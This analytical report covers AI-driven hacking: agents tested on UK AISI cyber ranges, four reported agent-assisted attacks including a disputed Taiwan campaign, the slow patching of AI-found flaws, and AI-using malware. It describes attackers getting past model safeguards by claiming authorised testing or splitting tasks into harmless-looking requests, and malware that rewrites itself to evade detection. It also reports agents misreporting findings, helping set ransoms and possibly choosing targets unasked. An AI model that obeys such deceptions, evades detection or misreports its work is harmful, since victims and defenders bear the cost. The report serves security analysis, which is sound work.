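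Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. They succeeded on nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of their abilities. Only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and for many tasks AISI had only an expert's estimate of the time. The 4.7-month figure is therefore uncertain, though leaving out any single model changed it by less than a month.

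Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. NIST, the US standards agency, ran one of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3, on The Last Ones. It finished once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model Hugging Face's staff had used. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. Many of the steps have to be completed before anything valuable is within reach, so an agent that usually stops halfway would be of little use to most criminals, but one success in ten attempts could still be useful to an attacker with many small targets.

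Later in the year, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on ten simulated operations with many stages. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. On a separate set of 226 challenges using real, up-to-date software and devices with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86, but none of the hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

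Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52 percent to Sol's 51 on tasks that required it. An attacker who can rent a better model every few months will achieve more break-ins, but this evidence suggests they won't be harder to detect.

### A network with no planted route

AISI intended its next range, Zero Energy, to stay difficult for some time. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many standard defensive practices. AISI did not deliberately include a route through it, so an agent had to find one the builders did not know about.

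AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved the range the first time it was used. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models received no human help, and AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards.

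*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost $50. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that some coverage compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the range, which doesn't show how long a human attacker would have needed.

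Even so, $168 is very little for an intrusion that used to require a skilled team, though a criminal would have other costs too.

AISI said that both models treated the network as a research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. The National Cyber Security Centre called the advance a "major step change" in the title of its response.

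Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78 percent, the chance of a perfect score would have been less than 5 percent (0.78^12 is about 0.05). But because all 12 runs were on the same network, they are much weaker evidence about how it would do on another company's. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an intruder has less to search but also fewer ways in.

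AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The range had automatic security controls but no security team watching it, so the test can't show whether the model would have gone unnoticed or could have kept its access once somebody responded. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test separately whether agents can break in from outside and whether they can spread from a foothold.

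OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had already announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported the rating.

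GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's findings. OpenAI relied partly on expert-led assessments, in which the model found flaws in a protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The experts may have given the model better tools or directions, or the two organisations may define "hardened" differently. Both sets of results indicate that the model can do a great deal of hacking alone, but there is some doubt about whether it can breach the best-defended systems.

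### What "autonomous" can mean

In all these tests a person sets the goal, starts the agent and leaves it alone until it finishes. The testers reasonably call this autonomous, but by that standard the SQL Slammer worm was also autonomous, even though its author had made every decision in advance. It helps to ask which decisions people made before and during the attack.

Reports on real attacks often give the share of the work that AI did. This is a good measure of the labour saved. If agents do a share *a* of the work of each attack, the same staff can run about

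1 / (1 − a)

times as many attacks as before, provided that the rest of the work takes as long as it used to. At 80 percent they can run five times as many, and at 90 percent ten times. At 99 percent they can run a hundred times as many. So the step from 90 to 99 percent multiplies a group's output by ten, just as the step from nothing to 90 did. The argument over "near" and "fully" autonomous sounds like a quibble, but a small remaining need for people can limit an attacker a great deal.

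The share of the work done by agents is a much better measure of labour than of human control. A person who spends five minutes a day approving an agent's next move does almost none of the work, but might still make all the important decisions and be able to stop the attack at any point.

### Four attacks compared

Anthropic, the Israeli company Dream and Google have published accounts of four attacks that are often cited in this debate. The dates given for the first, second and fourth attacks are the dates of the reports.

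| Attack | What people did | What the agents did | What the attackers took | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | Chose the crime and directed Claude | Surveyed networks, broke in, collected credentials and helped to set the ransoms | Data from at least 17 organisations | Anthropic |
| Espionage, November 2025 | Chose about 30 targets and approved the main steps | 80 to 90 percent of the work | Data from a small number of the targets | Anthropic |
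| Taiwan, July 2026 | Chose the first targets, set the aims and built the framework | Ran 12 waves of attack and changed methods between them | More than 2,500 personnel records, and access to 85 accounts | Dream |
| Credential theft, September 2026 | Deployed the framework | Harvested credentials in under six hours | Thousands of credentials | Google |

People started every one of these attacks, and in the first three they chose at least the initial victims. The Hugging Face incident differed from all of them in that respect.

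The extortionist of August 2025 seems to have worked alongside Claude throughout, much as a programmer works with a coding agent. But Claude took on some of the decisions, judging which stolen files mattered and, after reading a victim's financial records, suggesting how much to demand. A criminal would once have needed an accomplice with business sense for that.

In the espionage case, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, people stepped in at about four to six points in each campaign to make decisions, such as when to move from surveying a target to breaking in and which data to keep. The agents worked alone between these decisions, often making several requests a second. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a security company on a legitimate test.

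The operators also had to check what Claude told them, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also make the 80 to 90 percent figure less impressive, because if a person must verify every important finding, the work left to people may be the slowest part. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that researchers noted at the time how much human work the supposedly autonomous campaign still needed.

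Dream's account of Taiwan suggests that agents had taken over some of this checking by the following summer. The framework rejected seven of its own findings as false alarms. In one case, it suspected a database flaw but later found that a mail server had been slow to respond. It listed a finding as confirmed only after six rounds of verification, according to its logs.

The September case stands out for its speed. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google attributed it to a financially motivated group using several agents together. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". But the campaign's short duration doesn't show how little people did, since a group could spend weeks preparing a framework that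 it then uses for an afternoon. The group would also benefit from that preparation each time it reused the framework, as it would from the work of developing an exploit.

### The dispute over Taiwan

The Taiwan intrusion is the most detailed and most disputed of the four cases. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates it to 1 to 4 July 2026. Starting from one government website, the agents mapped 21 connected systems. They got into 85 employees' accounts and, by Tenable's count, copied 2,564 personnel records. The framework combined OpenClaw and Hermes Agent and ran up to eight sub-agents at once, each with its own target or method.

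The figures come from an archive of about 1,400 files that Dream found online and described as the attackers' complete workspace. Between attacks, the framework ran "Learning Cycles" (the term used in its logs), in which agents searched public research for techniques that might work on the systems they had found. It also estimated each plan's chance of success before trying it. It gave its most successful plan a 99 percent chance, and 84 of the 85 accounts then gave access to other government systems. All 84 successes depended on the same weakness, so they are closer to one correct prediction than to 84.

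The strongest claim is in the title of SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, also describes what appears to be the first fully autonomous operation of its kind. Dream's own blog post uses the weaker phrase "near-autonomous attack". It says the framework could adapt "without human intervention" during an operation, but that people must carefully adjust such a system when building it to work at this level.

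Taiwan's government confirmed that an attack had happened, but not that it was autonomous. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs described a hybrid of manual operations and attacks assisted by agents such as OpenClaw. Dream had not named the targeted government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's. Dream and the ministry were almost certainly describing the same campaign, since the ministry mentioned the same month and one of the same agents.

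Several security specialists agreed with the ministry. Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, told SC Media that people had chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework. They had also reportedly persuaded the underlying model that it was doing an authorised test, as the spies of 2025 had done with Claude. Surace thought the AI had "considerable operational freedom" after that. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that a capable operator was in charge.

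Putting the decisions in chronological order resolves most of this disagreement. The operators' known contributions came mainly before the attack, and the agents' came during it. "Near-autonomous" is the better description of the whole campaign, because it allows for the preparation and for the manual work that the ministry reported. The dispute can't be fully settled without knowing how much of that manual work took place during the four days, which is still unclear.

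Reports also conflict about what happened to Taiwan's energy companies. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the operation "moved into" at least seven of them and a nuclear safety agency. CPO Magazine calls these organisations victims. Dream, as quoted by CyberScoop, writes that the attacker expanded the operation to them and was "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning a system means looking for a way in. Blanchard and Satter also write that the agents scanned the nuclear agency. Dream's quoted words don't support the reports of a breach, which probably come from reading "expanded the operation to" as "broke into".

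In the same passage, Dream writes that "the attacker" did not stop at the primary targets, which could mean either the operator or the software. The agents only followed instructions if a person added the energy companies to a list. But if the agents chose the companies themselves, they extended a state's spying operation to the power sector without anyone deciding to. That would be a considerable step towards the fourth view, in which agents pursue victims that no attacker chose.

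Two models found their way through Zero Energy, where no one had deliberately planted a misconfiguration for them to find. That result casts doubt on another claim from August, four months earlier, when Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SC Media that an agent could not spot "the one weird misconfiguration a seasoned researcher would flag on sight". The agents in Taiwan may well have had that weakness, but it would be unwise to count on the next ones having it.

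### Why the public knows about these cases

Dream could study the Taiwan campaign because the attackers left their files exposed online, which more careful operators would not have done. If investigators learn most from attackers who make this mistake, the recorded cases will make attackers in general look less competent than they are.

Anthropic learned of its two cases because the attackers used Claude on the company's own machines, where it could examine their activity. Such evidence is already becoming harder to get. According to The Hacker News, Google suspects a group linked to China of breaking into other organisations' cloud computers to run an open-weight model where AI companies can't monitor it. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, has also reported a 2026 case involving an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

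Victims often can't tell what attacked them either. Hugging Face worked out from the volume of activity that agents were responsible, but a slower and more selective agent would leave a record much like a human intruder's. Victims have presumably blamed people for some attacks by agents. They could also mistake a person for an agent, since a person with good conventional tools can work very fast.

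The companies that report these attacks have a commercial interest in finding them. Dream, Google and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Anthropic offers Claude to defenders, so an attack by autonomous agents is good publicity for them, especially if it is the first. This doesn't make the reports false. Anthropic drew attention to findings that Claude had invented, which weakened its own story, and the Taiwanese ministry confirmed an attack that embarrassed it. But Blanchard and Satter note that Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, their news agency, so others have not been able to check its figures.

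The figures may also be unreliable because much of what Dream knows about the agents' decisions comes from logs that the attackers' framework produced, and the espionage case showed that an agent's account of its own success can be wrong. Stolen records and opened accounts can be checked against the government's systems, but the six rounds of verification can be checked only if somebody else reads the files.

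Finally, a few groups may account for many of the reports. Tenable's article sorts seven incidents under three actors. If the members of one group share a framework, three reports about them tell us less about how attackers in general behave, and are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Evidence that would show how common such attacks are

Hultquist told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is plausible, but "some capacity" includes a spy asking a chatbot to correct an email's grammar. We can't tell from striking cases what share of intrusions agents carry out, because nobody counts the other intrusions.

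The most useful evidence would be a random sample of past intrusions, including dull ones. The firms that investigate intrusions could answer the same questions about each: who picked the target, who chose each major step, and how often a person intervened. A sample of 300 would be large enough to be useful. If none of the 300 involved an agent, investigators could be fairly confident that agents carried out fewer than about 1 percent of all intrusions. If 30 did, the share would probably be between 7 and 14 percent. Both estimates assume that investigators can recognise an agent from the traces it leaves, which they would first have to test by mixing in staged intrusions whose attackers they knew.

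For single cases, the best evidence is the timestamped record of messages between the operator and the agents. It shows whether a person typed four instructions or four hundred over four days. Anthropic has such records for accounts on its service. Dream may have part of one in its archive, and police who seize an attacker's server could find the rest. An independent body could read these records without publishing anything that would help the next attacker, much as METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face incident.

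AI companies could also regularly publish how many accounts they close for hacking and how much of the hacking the AI did without instructions. These counts would miss everyone who runs an open-weight model, and they would rise whenever a company got better at detecting hacking. They would still be more informative than occasional reports on the most dramatic cases.

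## Whether flaws can be repaired before they are used

An agent that can cross a whole network by itself still needs a way in, most commonly a software flaw. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found that 32 percent of the intrusions it handled in 2025 began with an exploit (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). People who expect defenders to gain most are counting on AI to find flaws first, and it has become very good at this. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and the owners of the affected machines install it.

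### The life of a flaw

A flaw may sit in a program for years before anyone notices it. The person who finds it normally reports it privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. They check the report, change the code and test the change. Then they release a patch, often as part of a new version, and each owner has to install it. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner.

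A particular machine is in danger from the moment somebody has a working exploit until its owner installs the patch:

exposure = date of installation − date of the first working exploit

If the patch arrives before the exploit, the exposure is zero.

In this invented example, attackers learn about a flaw only by studying its patch, which shows what the maintainers changed. The maintainers take 20 days to produce the patch, and the owner of the affected system takes another 30 days to install it.

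| | Without AI | Defenders find the flaw 30 days sooner | Attackers also write the exploit faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | Day 40 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Patch released | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| First working exploit | Day 70 | Day 40 | Day 31 |
| Patch installed | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Exposure | 20 days | 20 days | 29 days |

Finding the flaw sooner makes every date 30 days earlier but leaves the exposure unchanged. If AI also lets attackers write the exploit in one day instead of ten, the owner is worse off.

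Early discovery does help if attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Suppose they would have had their own exploit by day 50. Without AI, the owner would be exposed for 40 days, so even the last column is an improvement. But the example assumes that the maintainers still need only 20 days when AI sends them many more reports.

### Two contests run by DARPA

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has twice tested whether machines can both find and repair flaws. In its Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016, seven computer systems attacked each other's software and repaired their own for several hours without human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million, then came last in a hacking contest against human teams. The Cyber Grand Challenge predates modern language models and used small programs written for the occasion. Its scoring did reflect one real risk of patching, since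 a system lost points if its repair slowed a program down or took it offline.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, systems that relied on language models competed to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. *SoK* (2026), which studies the results, describes the final as the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis. The organisers planted 63 flaws, and the seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent.

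The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per competition task, which isn't the same as the cost of repairing a flaw. The totals combine the results of all seven systems, so it's possible that no single system did as well. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for real flaws.

DARPA then paid the finalists to search other important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. This work was closer to ordinary repair than the contest was, because the teams had to deal with each project's maintainers, whereas a scoring system had judged the patches in the contest.

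### What Google and Anthropic have found and fixed

Google's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database program SQLite in October 2024. The developers repaired it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release, so users were never exposed. In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found its first 20 flaws, but withheld the details because the repairs weren't ready. Another Google agent, CodeMender, writes patches. It contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the six months to October 2025, and a person reviewed each one. These numbers are now old, and they don't give a repair rate because one counts flaws Big Sleep found and the other counts fixes CodeMender wrote.

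As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) publishes much fuller figures for open-source software, with a running count on a public dashboard. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports and knew of 629 patches. Of those reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers and might contain false alarms.

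The dashboard opened in May, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures at that time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 6.5 reports for every new patch it learned of.

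Some of the unpatched flaws were reported only recently. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave this as one reason why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and predicted that many more patches would land soon. More than five months later, even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39 percent of those flaws. The true share could be higher, because Anthropic may have missed some patches and some reports turned out not to need one. But the 90-day window has ended for all of them.

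VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, compared with Anthropic's 629, and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas Anthropic counted every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain some of its tone.

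VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and doubts that the rest were of much use to them. But the rest could equally have gone unused because defenders patched them in time.

The outlook is better where companies repair their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 97 by then. The companies had staff who could change the code without waiting for a volunteer. Outsiders can't calculate a repair rate for the Glasswing partners, because the partners patch much of their own software without announcing it. The best outside evidence is Mosk's study, which found no slowdown in repairs at the large US firms among the partners.

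### How fast attackers use flaws

Mandiant measures attackers' speed by mean time to exploit, the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known use of the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant estimated it at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that the first known use came, on average, a week before the patch.

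The average time from patch to first attack can be negative because attackers use some flaws before a patch exists. Suppose attackers first use two flaws 60 and 10 days before their patches, and three others 5, 10 and 20 days after. The average is minus seven days, although owners had at least five days to install three of the five patches. An average of minus seven therefore doesn't mean that attackers are a week ahead on a typical flaw. The average also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

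AI was not the main cause either. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and links the figure to attacks on network equipment such as routers, including some that used zero-days. The figure had reached minus seven days by the end of 2025, before the strongest hacking models of 2026 existed.

Agents can now exploit flaws that already have patches. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, cites tests in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, confirms that Google was describing one framework. Riley (2026),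 in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that it turned the patches into exploits without a human in the loop. Google's report therefore shows that such attacks happen but gives little idea of how common they are.

Zero-days and patched flaws require different defences. Installing patches faster does nothing against a zero-day, so defenders have to find the flaw before attackers do, which is a strong argument for projects like Glasswing. Early discovery gives no protection by itself when attackers use a framework to study patches, as in the invented example. Owners then have to install each patch within days or hours.

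Attackers may not have to wait for the official patch, because maintainers of open-source projects often repair the public code some time before they release a new version. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from such public clues, which weakens the custom of keeping a flaw secret until its patch is ready. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that appear in a project's main code but are missing from a released version. Bressers writes that searching for these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy.

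A recent trial by Microsoft and GitHub suggests how large the gap between repairing flaws and releasing the repairs can be. The two companies sent 99 private reports to six well-known projects. By 15 November, maintainers had repaired 55 of the flaws, but only 14 of the repairs had reached an official release, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a news report by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Users of the released versions still lacked the other 41 repairs, and if those were already in the public code, attackers could have been studying them.

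### The load on maintainers

Volunteers or a handful of core developers maintain much of the open-source software that companies depend on. One maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the trial, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repair depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers now use GitHub's private reporting channel "at record scale". In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

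Suppose the maintainers of a small project can repair ten flaws a month and receive ten reports. If AI raises the number of reports to 30 a month, the queue grows by 20 a month. After six months, 120 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait a year if the maintainers take them in order.

Maintainers can do much better by repairing serious flaws first, but they have to know which ones are serious. AI models have been poor at judging this. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* examined 27 flaws from the early Glasswing results that had entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one was critical according to independent scoring and the maintainers. In a later comparison that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings critical or high, while maintainers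 rated 51.3 percent that way. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, the ratings don't help maintainers decide what to repair first.

False reports also take up time. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick told the organisers of the GitHub trial that reading and understanding a report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any repair began. At that rate, Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take about 2,500 to 5,100 hours to read, an average of four to eight hours for each of the 680 projects. Some projects receive more than the average, other people and agents are sending them reports too, and a volunteer may have only a few hours a week.

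Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside reviewers examined were real. The reviewers examined only about a sixth of all candidates, and Help Net Security relays a warning that those examined in the first batch, at least, were unlikely to be a random sample. Results can be much worse without prior review. Anthropic's newer scanning service sends reports without human review to projects that sign up for it. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of the networking tool cURL rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only for those that can keep up.

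Another problem is that several people report the same flaw. VulnCheck found two entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November. Duplicates waste maintainers' time. But if two defenders found the same flaw independently, an attacker with a similar model might find it too, so it may deserve to be repaired first.

Some agents also annoy the people they are supposed to help. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes one that posted an apology and promised to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". The article also describes useful work by the security company Aisle, whose agent found three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

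cURL has responded by changing its rules. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche". Attackers can read these reports as well, but the maintainers can keep the private channel for flaws that would do serious harm. This seems a reasonable trade, provided that nobody finds a way to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

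### Reports that come with a repair

Another solution is to do more of the work before contacting the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI produced thousands of raw findings in the GitHub trial. GitHub staff removed the duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed what was left and proposed repairs, spending about two days on each project. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes related work on the core of the Linux operating system, in which Microsoft researchers sent 59 reports and maintainers accepted 38 fixes.

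These repair rates, 56 percent in the trial and 64 percent for Linux, are far above the 12 percent for Anthropic's reports. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the trial's six projects were receiving money from a GitHub security fund and Anthropic's reports went to hundreds of projects of all kinds. But maintainers have also repaired 80 percent of the 120 findings from KIberblick's small scanning service, all of which KIberblick checked before reporting.

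Careful checking limits how many flaws anyone can report. Anthropic describes human review as "the rate limiting step" and has not had time to report some of the flaws it has confirmed. This limit would ease if AI could reliably check findings and write good repairs. The AI Cyber Challenge suggests that AI can often write good repairs, but a maintainer still has to judge whether a patch removes the cause of the flaw and leaves everything else working. Tests may not be enough to show this for a large program used in thousands of ways.

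### Machines that wait for a patch or never get one

Healey's average of 243 days to install a patch is far longer than attackers now need to exploit a flaw, and some factories have to wait for a planned shutdown to install one. Equipment that its maker no longer supports, such as the Windows XP machine at the airport, may never get a patch. Without one, it stays exposed until someone replaces it or disconnects it from the network.

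Even a short exposure can be enough for attackers to do harm. Mandiant found that criminals who break into networks often hand their access to another group, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Some spies now put malware on routers and similar devices, where it routinely survives a restart and the usual attempts to remove it.

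Automatic updates are the most effective answer to slow installation. They work well for phones and browsers, and could reduce the 30 days in the invented example to one or two. But they can also spread a faulty update just as quickly. In July 2024 one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Software makers often guard against this by sending an update to a small share of machines first. This precaution made more sense when attackers needed weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. If they need only hours, they can attack the machines still waiting for the update.

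Memory-safe programming languages would reduce the number of flaws that need repair. Anthropic's dashboard lists about 95 of its findings with public CVE records, and roughly two thirds are memory errors, such as writing data outside the space set aside for it. The rest include logic mistakes, such as accepting forged certificates or checking logins incorrectly, which a developer can make in any language. Anthropic has searched a lot of old code in languages where memory errors are common, so the proportion is probably lower in software generally. Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language would introduce some new mistakes, and it wouldn't help a machine that never receives the new version.

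Owners who can't patch quickly can still make a flaw harder to use. In its May report, Anthropic recommended safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough activity logs, because these improve security even when a patch arrives late.

### How to tell whether repair is catching up

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly flaws are found and exploited. Defenders would need to track flaws until patches are installed to tell which side is getting ahead, but few published figures cover installation.

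The simplest improvement would be for Anthropic to group flaws by the month maintainers received the reports, and publish the share of each group that had a released patch after 30, 90 and 180 days. If those shares rose from one group to the next, that would be good evidence that repair was speeding up. The current total is harder to interpret because each new batch of reports lowers the share patched. A shrinking backlog of serious flaws would also be encouraging, as long as the search for new ones continued at the same rate.

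The median time to exploit would measure attackers' speed better than the mean, because a few old zero-days can pull the mean down. Investigators could also publish the proportion of exploited flaws that attackers first used before the patch, within a week after it, and later. If AI discovery is working, the proportion used before the patch should fall. If attackers are getting faster at studying patches, more of the remaining flaws should be exploited within the first week.

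The most direct measure is total exposure, added up over every machine. Suppose 1,000 machines have a flaw and attackers have an exploit on the day the patch is released. If 900 machines are patched after one day and 100 after 200 days, the total is 20,900 machine-days of exposure, although the typical machine is exposed for only one day. Getting the 900 patched immediately would reduce the total by about 4 percent, while replacing or disconnecting 50 of the other 100 on the first day would reduce it by nearly half.

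## Whether defenders can detect and stop an attacking agent

Some machines will always be unpatched, so defenders also have to notice intruders and stop them before they do much harm. Signatures help little against an agent that writes new commands for each victim, and Cohen's theorem rules out a perfect detector of any other kind. An imperfect detector can still be good enough if it catches most intruders and raises few enough false alarms that people can act on its alerts.

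### What an agent can and can't vary

Security teams warn each other about an attack by sharing its identifiers, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or a pattern of network traffic. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, a research review, explains that these identifiers become much less useful when malware generates new code on every machine. Polymorphic viruses caused the same problem in the 1990s, but language models make such variation easier to produce, even for less skilled attackers.

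An agent can also change its tactics, trying a stolen password on one network and a software flaw on the next. But whatever its tactics, to steal a company's data it has to get in, move to the machines that hold the data, and send the data out, and each step can leave traces on computers the company controls. Most attackers haven't changed their tactics much. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports Hultquist's view that they still exploit known weaknesses that haven't been fixed, but faster and against many more targets.

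Each step of an attack can look ordinary. On any working day in a large company, people log in from new places, open folders of personnel files for the first time, and upload several gigabytes to online storage services. One account that does all of this within ten minutes is much more suspicious. AI companies have a similar difficulty detecting misuse of their models. *LLMs & Ransomware*, from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports that criminals get past the safeguards by splitting malicious work into harmless-looking requests.

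### Malware that consults a language model

Some malware now gets part of its code or instructions from a language model while it runs. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described five kinds of malware with AI features.

| Malware | What it did | Maturity in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Obtained commands from a model to collect documents and information about the computer | Used in real attacks |
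| QUIETVAULT | Stole software developers' credentials, and used AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more | Used in real attacks |
| FRUITSHELL | Gave an attacker remote control, and carried text meant to get it past AI security tools | Used in real attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | Requested new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Had a model write code to search, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |

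Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, had discovered the first of these in July. Its *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) describes emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attachment installed LAMEHUG, which copied documents from the victim's main folders. The team attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists the program as the first known malware to query a language model as part of an attack.

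LAMEHUG was hardly an agent, because it ran whatever commands a language model returned without checking them. A fixed script could have done the same job, but its commands would have been in the file for a scanner to find.

One version of the PROMPTFLUX malware used Gemini to rewrite all of its own code every hour to avoid detection. But its developer had left the function that installed the new code switched off, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network.

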